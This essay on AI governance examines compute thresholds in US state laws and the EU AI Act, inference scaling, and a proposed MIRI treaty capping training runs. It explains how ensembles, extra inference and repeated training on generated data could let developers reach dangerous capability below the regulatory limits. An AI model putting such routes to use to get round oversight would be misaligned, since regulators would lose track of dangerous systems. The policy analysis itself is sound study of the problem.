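Sakana Fugu is an orchestrator whose components are frontier models. The developer of any component that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train has duties under the state laws, but Sakana AI doesn't take on those duties by building the orchestrator. The Illinois act excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. When three companies' models have revised one another's work, it could be hard to establish which of them materially contributed.

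### Whether inference scaling undermines the thresholds

Toby Ord argued against relying on training compute in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that each additional order of magnitude of inference compute improves performance by the same amount as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, so it takes about 1.4 orders of inference compute to match one order of pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP. By the same rule, one of the models in the worked example would need about 150 times the usual inference compute to perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

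Ord concluded that this "threatens to break this entire approach". Adding inference compute to the legal total wouldn't easily fix the problem, because a model's status would then depend on how each customer used it, and the thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models before anyone uses them.

By October, Ord had softened the claim, arguing in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean that governments should abandon them. Models above the thresholds also benefit from more inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of training compute. The measurements support this milder position, because most single techniques can replace only about one order of magnitude of training compute before the gains run out, whereas Ord's example replaces three.

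Ord's argument is stronger for people who need only a few answers. Someone seeking help with a chemical weapon can afford an enormous amount of inference compute for one task, even if using that much on every task would be far too expensive for a popular product. The Illinois act covers expert-level help with such weapons only when it comes from a frontier model, so it doesn't apply if a smaller model gives equally good help after running for much longer.

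Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. This could cover all ten models in the worked example. It would also cover any such model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so it would lose much of the simplicity of the current thresholds. Ord also proposes testing what models can do with large inference budgets and basing duties on the results. The EU could do this under its existing law, but Ord says California couldn't under SB 53.

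Developers can also use inference compute internally to train better models without releasing them. Ord notes that the EU threshold triggers oversight only once a model is on the market. New York and Illinois go further by requiring large frontier developers to send officials regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Proposals to regulate more than the model

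*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls the problem a "threshold decoupling gap". Developers can train a model below a threshold and then use inference compute to reach frontier capabilities without the additional scrutiny. The poster's example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. This shows that a model well below the EU threshold can match a leading one. It is weaker evidence that inference compute made the difference, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers. Better training methods or data could explain the match equally well.

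Caparelli Piochi proposes three reforms:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call.
- They would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum budget, not only at a standard one.
- For high-risk uses, they would log the model's full reasoning and let auditors read it.

AISI's cybersecurity results support the second reform, but the AI Act requires only developers of upper-tier models to test for systemic risks. Adding the reform to the EU's code of practice, as the poster suggests, would improve the tests of models already above the threshold. It wouldn't reach the developers below it, who create the gap, unless the Commission designated their models.

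A declared budget per call is also a poor measure of an ensemble's total compute, since an ensemble can make hundreds of calls that each stay within the limit. The poster acknowledges that agents can do this, and that a smaller model can inherit a larger one's abilities through distillation without needing more inference. For open models, which anyone can run, it proposes only that developers disclose the information in the model's documentation.

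Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want governments to look beyond the model. Nine of them work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from more inference compute, from tools and software built around a model, or from restricted resources such as classified data. To cover these gains, they propose adding four kinds of rules to the existing ones:

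- System rules would make companies test products that are much more capable than the models inside them.
- Company rules would cover internal review, accountability and the handling of risk across all of a developer's models.
- Agent rules would limit what AI agents can access and make it possible to trace an agent's actions.
- Cloud rules could require data centers to check who their customers are or watch for suspicious patterns of use.

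The system rules would have the clearest effect on the worked example, because the firm would have to test the service it sells. It would be hard, though, to pick out the few products that need such tests from the many that don't. Existing laws contain some company rules. Illinois, for instance, requires internal governance practices and outside audits, but only from developers that exceed its compute and revenue thresholds. A state could extend those duties to companies that build very capable systems from smaller models, but it would need another way to identify them.

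Rules for cloud computing would be the hardest to apply. Goemans and colleagues accept that privacy law may be an obstacle and that dangerous uses may not take enough compute to be noticeable. An ensemble that makes 150 calls to answer one question looks much like 150 customers asking one question each.

Goemans and colleagues cite the RSA experiment with Qwen3-4B as evidence that small models can catch up. Only the small model had extra attempts, so the experiment supports the general concern better than it supports a claim that frontier models have lost their importance. They also consider the objection that most impressive systems still depend on frontier models. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people can build something dangerous, even if the most capable systems remain out of their reach. This is a good reason to add rules for systems while keeping the rules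 for models, which is all they propose. Their employer would have an interest in sharing responsibility with the companies that build on its models, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a way to decide which models need further scrutiny. It is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help verify it. It also rises with the cost of training, so a compute threshold places little of the regulatory burden on small companies. Tests of capability measure risk more directly, but they take more work and can't be done before the model exists. Heim and Koessler do not present compute as a sufficient measure of risk. They think crossing a threshold should lead to notification and evaluation, and that the results should help decide what protections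 a model needs.

On this view, a small model that becomes dangerous with enough inference is a case the filter missed. The EU can still catch it through designation, at least if it is a single model, and developers can contest the presumption if the filter catches a harmless one. The state laws partly follow the same approach above the threshold, where they require large developers to define and test for dangerous capabilities, but they have no second check for models below it.

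Heim and Koessler also argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because less training generally produces a less capable model. This argument holds best when every model gets a similar amount of inference. The experiments with small models suggest that evasion is still difficult across a broad range of tasks, but much easier on tasks with a good verifier.

Their recommendation to count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They made it partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when developing Grok 4. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for each, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would put the model above the Illinois threshold, but it would fall below if only pre-training counted. The EU, New York and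 Illinois were right to include later training.

The case for a filter also depends on what happens to the models it catches. A developer whose model is caught unnecessarily may have to write a report or argue with the Commission, which is a tolerable burden for a rough measure to impose. Heim and Koessler's defense doesn't extend to a rule that bans training above a certain number of FLOP, because the number alone would then decide the outcome.

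## A proposed treaty that would cap training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a ban of that kind as the core of a proposed treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every mental task. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such an AI with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out the treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and the ban could last for decades. Scher and colleagues call their FLOP figures guesses and accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

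### What the treaty would ban and what it would allow

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a finished model | Banned |

Several models that anyone can already download used more training compute than the cap would allow. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. A new model like the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would be legal if the inspectors approved it. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

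Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their treaty would cap training runs instead. They set the cap low partly because algorithms improve. On past trends, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

The treaty defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters, so running a model does not count. Voting, routing and Mixture-of-Agents would remain legal at any scale. Training an orchestrator would count, but it takes little compute. TRINITY's search made 512 test runs per round, each with up to five replies of 4,096 tokens. If the component models had 100 billion active parameters, the search could run for about 1,600 rounds before it reached 10²² FLOP, counting everything those models read and wrote.

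The treaty would control chips as well as training runs. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility and list it in a register, which the country would update every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, including those behind services like ChatGPT, while inspectors checked that nobody used the chips for banned training.

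The limit of 16 chips makes sense for training. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size takes a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit restricts inference much less. If the chips ran gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, at a tenth of the speed assumed for training, they could still generate about 13 billion tokens a day. That is enough for some 270 attempts at a long task, using 50 million tokens each, without any inspector seeing them.

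In larger clusters, inspectors could slow the connections between chips, which matter much more for training than for inference. But the models in an ensemble exchange only text, and a draft of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes. The treaty treats separate machines as one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second. A connection at that speed could carry nearly 800,000 drafts a second. Slower connections would therefore barely affect an ensemble of small models, though they could slow a single large model spread over many chips more.

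In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately lower a FLOP limit, reduce the permitted cluster size or extend the research restrictions, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. The technical body could also test models trained under the treaty to see whether the limits were still low enough. It couldn't require tests of unchanged older models or of systems that combine them, although Scher and colleagues recognize that a new way of prompting could make an old model much more capable.

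### Closing the gap with inference alone

The largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the treaty's cap, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. If it takes between 1 and 1.4 orders of inference compute to replace each order of training compute, a model trained at the cap would need this much more inference compute to catch up:

- at a rate of 1: 10^2.7, or about 500 times as much
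- at a rate of 1.4: 10^(2.7 × 1.4), or about 6,000 times as much

An answer that takes the larger model one minute would take the smaller one between eight hours and four days on the same chips. This would be far too slow for a popular product but acceptable for a government or a laboratory with a few important questions.

The evidence doesn't show that inference compute can replace training compute over so large a gap. Ruiloba Portilla's rate covers only one order of magnitude of training compute and a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, where the best systems now score above 95%. More inference may get a small model to 70% but never to 95%. Villalobos and Atkinson allowed two or perhaps three orders of magnitude for a combination of techniques, which could just be enough, but that was a rule of thumb, not a measurement of any system.

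Brown and colleagues came close to directly testing whether repeated sampling can make up for capped training, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 they sampled was trained with slightly less compute than the cap allows. Its 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem nearly always included a right answer, but none of the methods tested for choosing an answer without the solutions was right even half the time. The smaller model might close much of the gap with larger ones where a reliable verifier exists, but elsewhere even 10,000 times the inference compute may achieve little.

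Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain viable if they leave room for what inference can add. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, mentored the project, but its conclusion fits the other measurements. If regulators want no system to perform better than a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and inference can replace one order of magnitude of training, the cap should be 10²⁴ FLOP. But Scher and colleagues chose that figure partly as a buffer against better algorithms, and the same buffer can't fully cover both algorithms and inference. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year despite the treaty, they would use up one order of magnitude in about two years and the whole gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude in less than six.

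### Models that are already public

Under the treaty, someone who wanted a powerful system could start with an existing model rather than one trained at the cap. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open, and accept that no treaty could stop people from using the open ones. The treaty would only prevent large amounts of further training.

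The public models are close behind the best private ones. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some skills, with six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a visual test that uses photos of furniture assembly. Distillation may also inflate the open models' benchmark scores. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic most of its recent revenue growth.

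An ensemble could make up some of this lag. On ARC-AGI-2, Land's solver improved on GPT-5.2 by about as much as OpenAI's next major version did twelve weeks later. If combining open models helped as much on other tasks, it would make up most of a four-month lag. Companies could also keep running the best closed models, and a similar gain from combining those would take performance about three months beyond the frontier at the time of the halt. Both estimates are generous, because Land used frontier models on a test where making many attempts helps, and the gains on most other tests were smaller.

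With a fixed set of models, more attempts eventually stop helping, but better ways of combining them could bring further gains. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' Weaver, for instance, got many more questions right than majority voting did from the same 100 answers. But selection can't exceed coverage, the share of questions that at least one attempt gets right, and methods that write new answers have so far seldom gone far beyond it.

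The treaty could restrict research into such methods. Its text mentions improvements in training, training spread over many sites and better chips, and Scher and colleagues' commentary adds advances in inference algorithms. Governments would interview researchers, track their employment and encourage whistleblowers, which is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But enforcement would be difficult because people outside those companies can also do this research. Land worked independently, and a full run of the solver cost about $2,400. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and many of them could try out a new prompt or voting rule without any company or data center operator noticing.

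Whether the treaty would be sufficient depends heavily on how capable existing models are when it begins. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it didn't seem obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence much. If a model could do that, they say, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. In their July 2026 version, they still believed the treaty would be sufficient "if implemented today". Public models were much stronger by then than in August 2025, so the claim needs to be tested again.

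### Using inference to make better models

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord also worries that developers will use inference to produce training data for a better model of the same size. Such a model would keep the improvement without needing extra inference for each answer.

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go. Like the Hex players in Jones's experiment, it combined a neural network with a search and learned by playing against itself:

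1. Before each move, the search calls the network thousands of times, so the two together play much better than the network alone.
2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the result of the game.
3. The improved network guides the next search, and the process repeats.

Within three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Its rating was then 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had therefore put much of what the search found into the network, but search still added more than 2,000 rating points.

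A language model would use long reasoning or many attempts in place of the search. The developer would keep the best answers, train the model to produce them directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. For essays, Ord suggests several rounds of editing, then selecting for originality and lack of errors. However, a model that judges essays can reward the wrong things, whereas Go always has a definite winner. Ord also warns that the process might level off quickly, need ever larger models or take years of engineering.

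The treaty covers part of this process, since its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. Inspectors would also see the data for every run above 10²² FLOP and could leave this kind of data generation off the list of approved methods. But smaller runs would avoid this inspection. In the earlier distillation example, writing the teacher's solutions takes 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and training the student on them takes 4.8 × 10²⁰, both below that threshold.

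A permitted cluster of 16 H100s could finish both steps in a little over three days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training, or in about two weeks if it generated text at a fifth of that speed. Even at the slower speed, a developer could repeat the process about two dozen times a year. The treaty's limits apply to each training run, and its definitions contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Such a rule would be easy to add, but compliance would be hard to verify on unmonitored chips.

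No public evidence shows how far a language model could improve in this way. Ruiloba Portilla finds this worry harder to dismiss than the one about inference after release, because falling inference costs make the data cheap to produce. It is also the more serious threat to the treaty, because thousands of people could use an improved model at an ordinary price, while only a few could afford a system that needs 6,000 times the inference.

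### What stricter rules would cost ordinary users

Lowering the cap to 10²³ FLOP would add a tenfold margin. An 8-billion-parameter model could then train on only about 2 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Existing assistants would keep working, and developers could still update them with limited further training. But new models for phones and laptops would probably be worse than the ones people already had. The lower cap also wouldn't restrict models released before the treaty.

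Regulators would have to lower the monitored level further to catch small runs on generated data. They would need to watch individual chips, because one H100 could train the student in the example in less than six days. This monitoring would affect university groups and small companies first. As algorithms improved, it might extend to home computers, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring those morally undesirable.

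Limiting the chips available for inference would affect existing models. The treaty would already let the United States and China limit yearly chip production, and let the technical body restrict how fast chips run. But a general shortage would hurt ordinary users before it stopped a determined one. If a data center can answer 100 million questions a day, a laboratory that wants 100 answers, each taking 6,000 times the usual compute, needs only 0.6% of its capacity. Halving that capacity would turn away 50 million ordinary questions, or make all of them slower and more expensive, and still leave plenty for the laboratory.

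A limit on each customer would be more precise, but it would rule out some legitimate long tasks, such as a large software project or a difficult proof. It would also reduce users' privacy, because AI companies would have to link each person's accounts and examine what they were doing. They already monitor use to some extent, for instance to find people who want help with biological weapons. But nobody would enforce the limit on a private cluster of 16 chips running open models.

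Tests of whole systems would come closest to measuring the actual danger. The technical body could require these tests for services that combine models, and run them with large inference budgets and the best known methods. Users would wait longer for new products and would not get the ones that failed, and the cost of testing could drive small companies out of the market. The technical body could also build and test the strongest system it can make from public models. This would barely affect ordinary users, and only this measure would show whether the treaty's limits were already too high.

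If that system turned out to be dangerous, however, lowering the training cap would come too late, and only controls on inference would remain. The tests would therefore be most useful before developers release a model's weights. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could begin now by agreeing on standards for open models that might help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Such standards would leave users with fewer free models that they can adapt and run privately on their own computers.
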